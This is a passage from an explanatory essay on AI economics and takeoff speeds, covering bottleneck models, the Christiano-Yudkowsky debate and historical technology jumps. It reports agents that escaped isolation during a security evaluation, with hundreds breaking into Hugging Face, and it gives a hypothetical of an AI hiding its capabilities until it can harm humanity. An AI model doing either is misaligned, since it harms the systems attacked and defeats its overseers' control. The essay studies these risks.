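Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to everything an economy produces. (This Jones is Charles Jones of Stanford.) They call the tasks weak links because the scarcest task limits total output. They use the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), to measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is θ in another form, with σ = 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. They set σ to 0.3, which means tighter bottlenecks than 0.5 does.

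They then imagine that AI does some tasks infinitely well while everything else stays the same. If those tasks account for a share *k* of national income, output rises by the factor *(1/(1 − k))^(σ/(1 − σ))*. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, and making it infinitely productive would add less than 1 per cent to output. Doing the same for all cognitive tasks, which they take to be a third of the economy, would add just under a fifth. On this calculation, an AGI that could do nothing physical would raise living standards in the example from 1 to about 1.2. This gain is so small that intermediate systems could not reduce it by much.

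The result depends heavily on σ. For cognitive tasks, the gain is 50 per cent at σ = 0.5, and output more than triples at σ = 0.75. The result also assumes that no workers or machines move to other tasks. If all those used for cognitive work could move to the remaining tasks without losing productivity, those tasks would have 50 per cent more labour and equipment, and output would rise by 78 per cent. That assumption is too optimistic, since an accountant can't become an electrician overnight, but assuming that displaced workers stay idle is too pessimistic.

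The difference is far greater for 95 per cent automation. With σ = 0.3, doing 95 per cent of tasks infinitely well raises output 3.6 times if nobody moves to the other 5 per cent, and about 72 times if everybody does. Either way, output stays finite, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti give examples of such tasks, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten classroom. Unlimited growth becomes possible only when the last weak links are automated.

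The history of computing supports a low σ. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of the economy's income should have kept growing. Jones and Tonetti show that the share rose to about 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. They also estimate that freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 would have eliminated at least 87 per cent of American productivity growth between then and 2023. So the growth came mainly from extending machines to new tasks, and only improving them at old tasks would have added little. The 87 per cent estimate is weaker evidence because it relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic", and the estimated advantage of machines over people nearly disappears if the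 true rate of automation was half as high.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to weak links. But people who agree that weak links limit growth can still expect very different futures. When Jones and Tonetti project the past pace of automation forward, American growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. When they let the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes explode around 2060. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because he expects automation to come earlier. Earlier automation would also leave less time for intermediate systems to be useful.

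Weak links can also hold back the benefits of intermediate AI more than its dangers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that a chain works only if every link holds, so a single failure breaks it. Speeding up growth requires automating the vast majority of the links. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering may therefore do little for growth, yet a criminal could use it to hack the financial system. If he is right, people may face some of the worst risks of advanced AI before they get most of its benefits, and the share of the benefits that intermediate AI brings can be a poor guide to the share of the risks.

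### When one bad part spoils the product

Some work is more fragile than a harmonic mean suggests. In O-ring production, which economists named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, the qualities of the tasks multiply. If a product needs ten steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, only about one product in a thousand works. Perfecting nine of the steps raises the success rate to 50 per cent, and perfecting the tenth raises it to 100 per cent, so the last step accounts for about half of the total gain.

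The example leaves out an effect described in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026). When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the freed time on the others. Suppose the person responsible for all ten steps now spends the whole day on the tenth and raises its chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent. The product then works 90 per cent of the time without any AI on the last step, so automating that step perfectly adds only 10 percentage points. People's ability to concentrate on what machines can't do makes intermediate AI more valuable and leaves less for AGI to add.

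Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can also raise workers' incomes, because automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable. The usual indices of AI exposure, which add up a job's automatable tasks, therefore overstate how many people will lose their work.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the next, so a firm may do best to automate several at once or none at all. Machine quality can then improve smoothly for years while a firm changes nothing, until a small further improvement makes it worth automating a whole group of tasks. The firm's output would then jump, even though AI's abilities had improved gradually.

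### Working together as a threshold

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, look for a jump in a different place. In this Google DeepMind working paper they separate competence, which is skill at particular tasks such as coding or writing, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. In their illustrative economy, a firm with *m* workers produces this much per worker:

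*output per worker = L · e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) · (1 + m)^(y − 1)*

*L*, the firm's competence, is a harmonic mean of the workers' average skills, so a firm of brilliant coders who write badly has a low *L*. The middle factor is the benefit of dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor is the burden of coordinating with more colleagues, and *y* is the workers' average coordination ability. If *y* is below 1, this burden eventually outweighs the benefit of dividing up the work, and output per worker peaks at a size of *1.75/(1 − y) − 1*. That size is 6 workers for *y* = 0.75, 16 or 17 for 0.9, and 174 for 0.99. If *y* is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker.

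The competence of AI agents doesn't affect the best size for a firm of them. If agents become ten times as skilled, each firm becomes ten times as productive, but a firm that worked best with seven agents still does. Better coordination has little effect until coordination gets close to 1. Then, in a large enough market, production moves from many small firms to a single enormous one whose costs keep falling as it grows. Current AI models have matched or overtaken people in many fields but are still poor at coordinating, which Imas and colleagues think helps explain why the economy has changed so little.

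AI could cross this threshold before or after it reaches AGI. In the illustrative economy, the best human coordinators have a *y* of 0.97. An AI that did all intellectual work, including managing others, exactly as well as the best people would qualify as AGI but still have a *y* below 1. AI agents with modest skills could cross the threshold sooner, because copies of one model may be able to pass their full working state to each other, which people can't do. The largest jump in value could therefore come after AGI, or from an intermediate system.

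In their model, a group can also be worth more than its members' test scores suggest. Six coders and six writers each have a competence of 1.8 when working alone, because each is good at one skill and bad at the other. A team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. So AI that beats the average person on tests can still do worse than an organisation of people with complementary skills. When the three economists add AI that roughly matches the average person in both competence and coordination, nobody in the example loses a job, but specialists' wages fall by 30 per cent. Imas also expects AI's real-world effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure.

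It is unclear how far these results can be relied on. The sharp change at exactly 1 follows from the assumed formula, and Imas and colleagues present their results as scenarios, not forecasts. They treat whether AI will cross the threshold as an open empirical question. In the studies they cite, systems made of several language models failed on 41 to 87 per cent of benchmark tasks, and adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39 to 70 per cent worse. They also cite, as evidence against current models, an episode from July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated built a message board during a security evaluation, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were failing at their assigned task, but a joint intrusion by 700 of them does little to show that agents can't coordinate.

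### Why faster research is not yet welfare

A 22.5-fold speed-up in research would improve people's lives by less than a factor of 22.5, partly because research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Benjamin Jones notes that his formula gives the immediate effect on the rate of progress, and that the long-run effect on growth is likely to be smaller. Charles Jones and Tonetti assume, following earlier research, that each doubling of the stock of ideas makes further ideas four times as hard to find. If research effort then stays constant, a lasting 22.5-fold speed-up eventually makes the stock of ideas only about 2.8 times as large as it would have been. The 14-fold speed-up from automating nine tenths of the tasks makes it 2.4 times as large. Automating the last tenth therefore supplies about 23 per cent of the gain in the stock of ideas, compared with 39 per cent of the gain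 in research speed. A richer economy would also spend more on research, so the final difference would be larger than these figures suggest.

Fields also depend on one another. Benjamin Jones describes a double bottleneck in which slow tasks limit each field and slow fields limit the economy. If half of all industries became ten times as productive and the other half stayed the same, overall productivity, calculated as a harmonic mean, would be only 1.8 times as high. Similarly, someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease, so a long, healthy life requires progress against many diseases at once. This is a reason to think narrow systems that each excel in one branch of medicine could leave a good deal for AGI to add.

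Next, somebody has to put the discoveries to use. The Economic Innovation Group argues in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that ideas will still face barriers to implementation, so having many more of them would not automatically produce growth. Even if AI designs a drug quickly, regulators must approve it and factories must make it before it can cure anyone.

Output is an imperfect measure of welfare. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that real GDP growth could in principle fall during full automation, even if growth was explosive in every intuitive sense. Total output also gives little indication of whether people could have a particular technology, such as a way to copy a human mind onto a computer or a defence against an engineered virus. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number and abilities of AI workers, and estimating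 how long they would need. It knows of only one public attempt, Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in weeks. Until there are more such estimates, claims about what AGI would add to human welfare rest mostly on analogies with economic growth.

Small accelerations can still be worth a great deal if they last. In one of Jones's examples, AI becomes infinitely good at half of the work that machines already do in research, and takes over no human tasks. That raises the rate of progress by only 44 per cent. But if American productivity growth rose by the same proportion, from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards would multiply about fifty times over 150 years. An intermediate system with that effect would move the example from 1 to 50 without AGI. Because that would take 150 years, it is a serious alternative to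 AGI only for someone who expects AGI to be very far off or is willing to wait.

### Substitutes and complements

Diminishing returns and bottlenecks apply at the same time. Suppose, for example, that living standards depend on two equally important tasks, both at 1 today. Intermediate AI raises the first to 100 and AGI later raises the second to 100, so living standards again end at 100. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, living standards are their ordinary average and reach 50.5 after the first step. If each task instead limits how much the other contributes, so that living standards are the harmonic mean, the first step raises them to only 1.98.

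| Share of total value from intermediate AI | Linear value | Logarithmic value | η = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks are perfect substitutes | 50% | 85% | 99% |
| Tasks combine as a harmonic mean (θ = −1) | 1% | 15% | 50% |

In the bottom right-hand corner, the two steps are worth exactly the same because the two forces cancel. The second task still severely limits output, but an improvement matters much more to people at 1.98 than to people at 100.

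If output has a constant elasticity of substitution σ and people have CRRA utility with curvature η, progress on one task makes progress on another more valuable when 1/σ is greater than η, and less valuable when it is smaller. With σ at 0.5, the balance point is η = 2. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, it is 3.3, so bottlenecks outweigh diminishing returns at both of the usual values of η. The condition leaves out people's freedom to move to other work, the choice of who benefits, and the goods that don't lose value as people get richer. Still, even a curvature of 2 may not outweigh strong bottlenecks, so diminishing returns alone can't settle the question in favour of intermediate AI.

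Incremental AI gains reduce the remaining value of AGI where AGI would provide similar benefits, and can increase it where AGI would make those gains more useful. For example, a good AI tutor reduces how much a perfect one would add. But if AI already designs drugs faster than hospitals can test them, an AI that could speed up testing is worth more than it was before.

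## Judging whether a system just short of AGI delivers nearly as much

Bottleneck formulas give the output of an AI that does nine tenths of all tasks, but they don't show whether anyone will build and deploy such a system before AGI arrives. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* argues that someone will. If he is right, AGI might raise living standards in the example from 80 to 100, rather than from 5 to 100.

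His argument has two premises:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI will have almost as much effect on economic growth and military strength.

So the extremely capable AI will arrive in a world that earlier systems have already transformed. Christiano gives the example of an AI that makes the economy grow by 50 per cent a year, followed some years later by one that makes it grow by 100 per cent.

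The first premise rests on a rule of thumb that *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* quotes. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Yudkowsky.) For most things people want to make, a slightly worse version is easier to work out, so if many people are trying and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will make it first. Christiano adds a financial motive. If a sum of money would train an AI able to take over the world, then half that sum, spent six months earlier, would have trained one able to transform it, and its owner would have made enormous profits for those six months.

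The argument depends mostly on the second premise, because "slightly worse" is ambiguous. If it means that the earlier AI has nearly the same ingredients, the first premise is easy to accept, since almost every invention has a predecessor like that, but whether similar ingredients produce similar effects remains open. If it means "nearly as useful", the second premise is true by definition, and the first has to guarantee that somebody builds such a system. In a running commentary on the essay and several online conversations in 2021, Yudkowsky mostly disputes the step from ingredients to effects.

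### Most of the technology, little of the effect

Yudkowsky argued that an AI with 95 per cent of a later system's technology need not have even 10 per cent of its effect. He knew of no earlier cryptocurrency that had 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers' early prototypes were not working aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent more slowly. AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein shapes, but the first AlphaFold was not.

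Steady progress on one measure can also produce a sudden change on another. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Something similar happened with OpenAI's GPT language models, whose scores on a standard test of predicting text mostly followed the existing trend. But, as the writer Gwern objected, nobody could have said beforehand which score would make a model useful.

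Christiano replied that his claim is that earlier systems will be able to do practically the same things as the decisive one, and that he makes no claim about shares of technology. He offered to predict gradual progress on any measure his opponents cared about, including the money AI earns and the jobs it does. He said that if they could not name such a measure, he would be sceptical that the sudden change they expected meant anything.

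Christiano expected gradual progress because few large gains are left to find in a field where many people are already working. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, was a real jump, but he attributed it to how little effort had gone into computer Go before a large laboratory took it up. He put the jump at some years of progress, not decades. He expected companies to be investing trillions of dollars in AI by the time AGI was close. A new method might still replace the old one, as cars replaced horses, but new methods usually start out worse, and people notice that they are improving faster and invest in them before they take the lead.

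It is difficult to decide what counts as a field. Flight was fairly crowded in 1903 if one includes balloons and airships, but few people were working on powered aeroplanes. If a small group reached AGI by an unfashionable method, one could always say afterwards that the method had been an uncrowded field. Christiano predicts that an unexpected method will rarely overtake the best existing one quickly at something people care about a great deal, and he answers that this prediction doesn't depend on whether a field is called crowded. His critics reply that rare inventions may still account for much of the total effect of technology.

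Yudkowsky thought Christiano's picture assumed too much competence. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, a fact that people could discover but few have. In Christiano's future, hardly any profitable secrets remain on the way to AGI. Yudkowsky pointed out that no vaccine factories were waiting when Covid-19 arrived, although they would have been worth a fortune. The large sums now going into AI make it less likely that a cheap improvement to existing methods goes unnoticed, but they are weaker evidence that somebody is already trying every method that would work.

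### Fixed costs and thresholds

Christiano accepts an exception for technologies that produce nothing until someone has spent a huge amount, so that nobody can make a cheap, inferior version first. The first one that works may then be far better than whatever it replaces. He thinks this is uncommon, and treats nuclear weapons as about the most extreme plausible case. Even there, he argues, it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions of dollars more after the first bombs to achieve a significant improvement in destruction per dollar.

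According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the conversations, gave another reason not to generalise from the bomb. He argued that it relied on "entirely new physics", so people had grounds to expect a jump before anyone tested a bomb. He saw no comparable feature of AI. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to forecasting by counting past inventions. He thought forecasters should study how intelligence works instead, because physics determined the effect of the first city-destroying bomb, however modest the first telescope or steam engine had been.

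Thresholds can also occur without a large payment. Aeroplanes had been improving for years before one could cross the Atlantic nonstop. The record crossing time then fell abruptly, because aeroplanes were already much faster than ships. An aeroplane with 95 per cent of the necessary range could not have made the nonstop crossing, though it could have flown from London to Paris.

The high cost of training is, by itself, a weak reason to expect a jump. Training a leading AI model is expensive and running a copy is cheap, which looks like the exception Christiano describes, but a developer can spend a tenth as much and get a smaller model that is still useful. The transatlantic case is closer to what Yudkowsky needs, but he would have to show that most of AGI's benefits are like the crossing rather than the flight to Paris.

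### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite example is human evolution. He says that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Natural selection made a fairly small number of genetic changes to animals that could chip stone and outwit one another, and their descendants eventually built nuclear reactors. He takes this as proof that a modest change in design can extend a mind's abilities to many fields at once.

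Alexander roughly estimates the speed by analogy with evolution, a comparison he calls very forced. Humans and chimpanzees separated about 7 million years ago, and complex animals go back about 500 million. If AI research began in 1955 and moved through the same stages in proportion, it would take only about a year to get from a chimpanzee's level to a human's. A chimpanzee-level AI would probably do little for the economy, so such a takeoff would be fast by Christiano's standard.

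Christiano answers that evolution didn't select for the ability to produce science or technology. A chimpanzee's survival depends little on the abilities that make humans powerful, so simple changes that would greatly improve those abilities could go unused for millions of years. But AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they will make such changes as soon as they can. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but a company that had cared about profit would never have had that jump.

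Yudkowsky agrees that the path should look at least somewhat different when people deliberately aim for general ability, but he denies that this makes a smooth path the default. He argues that the small change that made humans so capable still exists somewhere among the possible designs, and developers might find it late.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's answer into two claims. It gives roughly a 50 per cent chance that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and roughly a 30 per cent chance that humans will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems. If the two claims are independent, the answer has about a 15 per cent chance of being right as stated. Progress could still be gradual for other reasons, so this does not imply an 85 per cent chance of a fast takeoff, and the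 post reports only a small shift towards expecting a very fast one.

The post also describes how culture might suddenly become useful without any sudden change in the brain. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time. On average, the first mistake then comes on the tenth attempt. At 95 per cent it comes on the twentieth, and at 99 per cent on the hundredth. As copying gets more reliable, each further improvement does more to let knowledge build up. If this explains human success, culture was worth little until other skills had improved, so evolution didn't neglect a useful ability for millions of years. An ability that AI systems still lack could likewise be worth little until their other abilities improve.

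Developers also may not notice every important improvement. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critical book *Perceptrons*. Developers of modern models choose a training task, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model to do it well, so they don't design its abilities directly. If they can't specify the ability they want, they may train for something easier to measure and get the ability later as a side effect, much as evolution did.

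Still, animals differ from AI systems in one way that favours Christiano. An animal has to find food, escape predators and raise young by itself, so it gains little from excelling at one thing if it is bad at the rest. An AI can leave the tasks it does badly to people. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* mentions this only in a note, but it may be the best reason to think that a nearly general AI would be worth far more than a nearly human animal. The chimpanzee case shows that a large jump in effect is possible, but not that one is likely.

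### A pile just short of critical

Christiano also considers self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He expects an AI that is mediocre at this to come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies with an analogy to a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. Each neutron in a pile can split an atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each one in this generation. A difference of 0.2 per cent in this factor can determine whether the reaction dies out or grows. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and has a factor of 0.999, practically none are left after 10,000 generations, whereas a factor of 1.001 produces about 22 million.

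An AI would be just short of critical if each improvement it made led, on average, to slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, so that its progress eventually died out. A very slightly better AI would keep improving. As Christiano says, a mediocre self-improver would come before the great one, but it might come only a month or an hour before.

Alexander finds the analogy to a nuclear chain reaction confusing because AI has no equivalent of neutrons being lost. An AI that has improved itself stays improved, so any AI that can do so consistently is in a sense critical, and what matters is how fast it improves. But the growing difficulty of research plays a role similar to neutron loss, because progress slows if research gets harder faster than the AI gets smarter.

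The analogy also leaves out human researchers. If neutrons keep arriving from outside, a pile below the critical point multiplies them. Each one leads to 10 in total when the multiplication factor is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. If human ideas are like the outside neutrons, an AI that couldn't sustain progress alone could still make human researchers 10 or 100 times as productive. The near-critical system would be very valuable, as Christiano's argument requires. That value would matter little if AI went from 0.9 to 1 within a few weeks, because hardly anyone would have time to use the system.

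Christiano expects that transition to take years, because people are already improving AI, and AI will become the main source of progress only when it contributes about as fast as they do. If AI's output has been doubling every year, the next doublings might take six months, then three, and so on. In Alexander's version, the human labour behind each breakthrough keeps falling until it reaches a thousandth of an hour, so removing the last of it makes almost no difference.

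Yudkowsky and Christiano both accept that an AI able to improve itself to superintelligence in two years will come before one able to do it in two hours. The precise point of disagreement they found is whether the slower AI will come more than two years earlier. Christiano guesses that the time needed halves roughly every year. At that rate it takes about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours, so the slower AI would finish long before the faster one existed. If the time halved every month, the faster AI would arrive after 13 months, when the slower one was only about halfway through. Cotra, who also took part, suggested that both men expect the time to fall from infinity to a finite number at some point. Yudkowsky expects the first finite number to be small, and Christiano expects it to be large.

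### Useful systems that nobody is allowed to use

Yudkowsky also doubted that nearly general AI would be put to use even if it worked. By 2021 it was possible to design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time went on testing and approval, so designing one in an hour would hardly speed up its release. He thought AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car, because only the car would need a government's permission. Such barriers are one reason he expected economic growth to look normal until the end.

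Christiano replied that housing and medicine are the wrong industries to watch. He expected early growth in factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and computer chips, and thought it unlikely that every country would block all of them. Cotra added that companies could use AI in their own software, chip design and logistics without asking anyone's permission. Google was already using it to distribute work among its chips. Christiano accepted that if people refused to use AI for AI research and then changed their minds, a sudden takeoff would be very likely.

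An AI might also hide what it can do. Alexander describes one with an effective IQ of 200 that wants to destroy humanity, needs an IQ of 800 to build the weapon, and doubles its IQ every six months. Its best plan is to appear harmless for a year. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of its plans would have reason to do nothing, but might act once it could hide all of them.

These two replies are better arguments for expecting a sudden disaster than for expecting a sudden benefit. If the law keeps a nearly general AI from building houses, it also keeps a law-abiding AGI from building them. AGI could get around the law only by persuading the government to change it or by ignoring it. So when regulation limits the effect of intermediate systems, people who expect AGI to obey the law may have little reason to expect much more from it.

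### When nearly as capable means nearly as valuable

An example shows what the second premise requires. Suppose AI does every step of its work with the same reliability, and living standards are 1 if it always fails and 100 if it never fails. In the first case, each step is useful by itself, as when people need many separate documents translated. In the second case, the work comes in projects of 100 steps, and a project is worthless unless every step succeeds.

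| Reliability at each step | Living standards if each step counts | Living standards if all 100 must succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90.1 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 95.1 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 99.0 | 37 |
| 99.9% | 99.9 | 91 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

An AI that is 95 per cent reliable delivers about 95 per cent of the total gain in the first case and less than 1 per cent in the second. Yet neither column shows a sudden jump as reliability improves. If developers cut the error rate by nine tenths every year, living standards in the second case rise from 1 to 37 in one year and to 91 the next. The AI that raises them to 37 is valuable, but a much better one replaces it within a year.

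People can move work from the second case towards the first by checking each step. An engineer who does this with a 95 per cent reliable AI has to redo only five steps in a hundred. This works less well if checking takes as long as doing the work, or if the project moves too fast for anyone to check.

A system just short of AGI therefore delivers nearly as much value if partial success is worth something or people can finish the work, developers have a reason to release the system, and users have the time and permission to use it. It can fall well short if only a complete result counts, if an unavoidable fixed cost rules out a cheaper version, or if AI improves itself through the intermediate range before anyone can adopt it. It can also deliver nearly as much wealth as AGI but far less power, since coming a close second in a war may be worth nothing.

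Even if Christiano's inference holds, it gives little support to stopping at safe tools. His second premise covers military strength as well as growth, so an AI that delivers nearly all of AGI's benefit may also be nearly as dangerous. The case for stopping well short of AGI needs the stronger claim that much weaker systems would deliver most of the benefit.

Christiano drew a different conclusion in *paulfchristiano's shortform* (2023). If systems that aren't AGI transform the world first, he wrote, he would not care nearly as much about the concept of AGI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that language models might have as much effect as the internet and still provide little information about AGI. He thought they lacked the ability to keep inventing new concepts, correcting their own mistakes and building on the results without going astray. Once people widely knew how to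 build a system with that ability, he thought a radically superhuman one could plausibly follow within two years. He said his proposal about what language models lack was "admittedly not based on much" and that he could be wrong.

### The odds, and the dispute since 2025

The two camps disagree less than their arguments suggest. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, measured by how quickly world output doubles, at about 30 per cent. He gave the more extreme version Yudkowsky imagines a 10 to 20 per cent chance. Yudkowsky gave no comparable figure, but allowed that the transition to superintelligence could take anywhere from hours to a couple of years. In 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's gradual version a 69 per cent chance, about 4 points lower than before the debate. In a small survey of readers, the median view moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from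 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky).

Takeoff could be quick even if Christiano is right about continuity. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson assumes no discontinuity and still gives about a 15 per cent chance that AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in under a year. He gives about a 60 per cent chance that this takes less than five years.

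Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find an earlier event on which they disagreed, because steady growth looks the same beforehand whether or not it ends in sudden death. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. That counts only slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, since both had thought it unlikely and the result doesn't show whether systems just short of gold were useful.

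Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the case for alarm in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's fictional scenario, a company runs a new model on a vast number of chips, and it becomes far more dangerous than anyone there realises. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, and the philosopher William MacAskill both objected that it relies on a large, sudden jump in ability without making a good case for one. If abilities rise gradually, people can learn from weaker systems and use them to make the next ones safer. Defenders of the book replied that there will still be a first AI that could defeat humanity, and that tests on weaker ones cannot fully prepare people for it. That reply may be enough to defend the warning, but it does not show that AI just short of AGI would be of little use, a separate claim that does require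 something like a jump.

Christiano's version has become harder to combine with very early dates for AGI as time has passed. Suppose somebody in December 2026 expects AI to double world output during 2029. For the takeoff to count as gradual, output must first double over the four years from the start of 2025 to the end of 2028. Output grew by roughly 3 per cent a year in the first two of those years, so it would have to grow by about 37 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Anyone who thinks that impossible but keeps the 2029 date is predicting a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure, even if AI's abilities improve smoothly throughout.

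## Measuring jumps in past technologies and recent AI models

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly from individual cases, such as Bitcoin, AlphaGo and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. A count of jumps across many technologies would be better evidence, but it requires a measure that works for ships, bombs and chess programs.

Years of progress at the old rate, introduced earlier as the size of a discontinuity, are such a measure. To calculate them, fit a trend to the earlier records, work out how long the new gain would have taken, and subtract the time since the last record, because ordinary progress would have supplied part of the gain anyway. For a quantity that grows by a fixed proportion *g* each year:

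*jump in years = ln(new record / last record) / ln(1 + g) − years since the last record*

For the earlier example of an overnight 2.6-fold gain on a trend growing by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives 0.956 / 0.095, or ten years. If the last record was three years old, the jump is seven years. For a measure that rises by a fixed amount each year, the progress in years is the gain divided by that amount. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a five-year-old record of 600 units on a trend rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is a hundred years' progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

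The size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends as much on the old rate of improvement as on the new system. A 2.6-fold improvement equals 96 years of progress at 1 per cent a year, but less than two and a half years at 50 per cent. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. At the old pace, that gain would have taken roughly another 5,600 years. AI Impacts, using fuller data, puts the jump at about 7,000 years.

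The measured size of a jump also depends on the curve used to project the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It came about 400 years early compared with an exponential projection of British warship sizes. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that pointed to infinite size in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

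### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, using its own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis, and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a hundred years. Many of these came from sparse or erratic records that made the next value hard to predict. AI Impacts therefore also judged whether each jump was a clear break from a well-defined trend. Ten events had jumps of more than a hundred years that met this standard.

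| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Practical result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Four taller pyramids within about a century, then nothing taller for nearly 4,000 years |
| *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 | Ran at a loss for years |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Failed after about a month |
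| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Gave lasting fast communication |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 | Four times as fast as the best liner |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest span | Over 100 | Became the world's busiest road bridge |
| Atomic bomb | Energy per weight | About 7,000 | Not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives |
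| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 | Too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city |
| Intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Warmest superconductor (a material without electrical resistance) | 140 | Worked above 90 kelvin, when theory had seemed to set a limit near 30 |

About a third of the trends had at least one of these large, clear jumps. That is an upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looks at 50 technologies and finds big jumps in 12. It gives a rough guess that a closer look would confirm a third of those 12, or 4 of the 50, and says even this may be too high.

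Large, clear jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend, and 38 per cent in trends that had at least one such jump. So even where a technology jumped, most of its progress came in smaller steps.

Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic, where a vehicle or cable is useless until it reaches the other side. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, but aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can cross only if it starts at about 7,000 knots. The fastest earlier aircraft on the list flew at 288 knots. Grace points out that someone following rocket development could have predicted that jump,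 so a jump caused by a threshold can be large without being surprising.

Like the atomic bomb, the superconductor depended on new basic science. Other jumps owed a lot to one person's enthusiasm. Grace's best explanation for the *Great Eastern* is that its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good.

Jumps were also most common in qualities that people like but that aren't the main thing they want. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps of more than ten years' progress, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. AI Impacts found few jumps in measures closer to a product's whole purpose. For example, penicillin didn't cause a jump in American syphilis deaths, partly because doctors already had a fairly effective treatment. This supports Christiano, who expects steady progress on whatever people care about most, though AI Impacts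 checked few measures of that kind.

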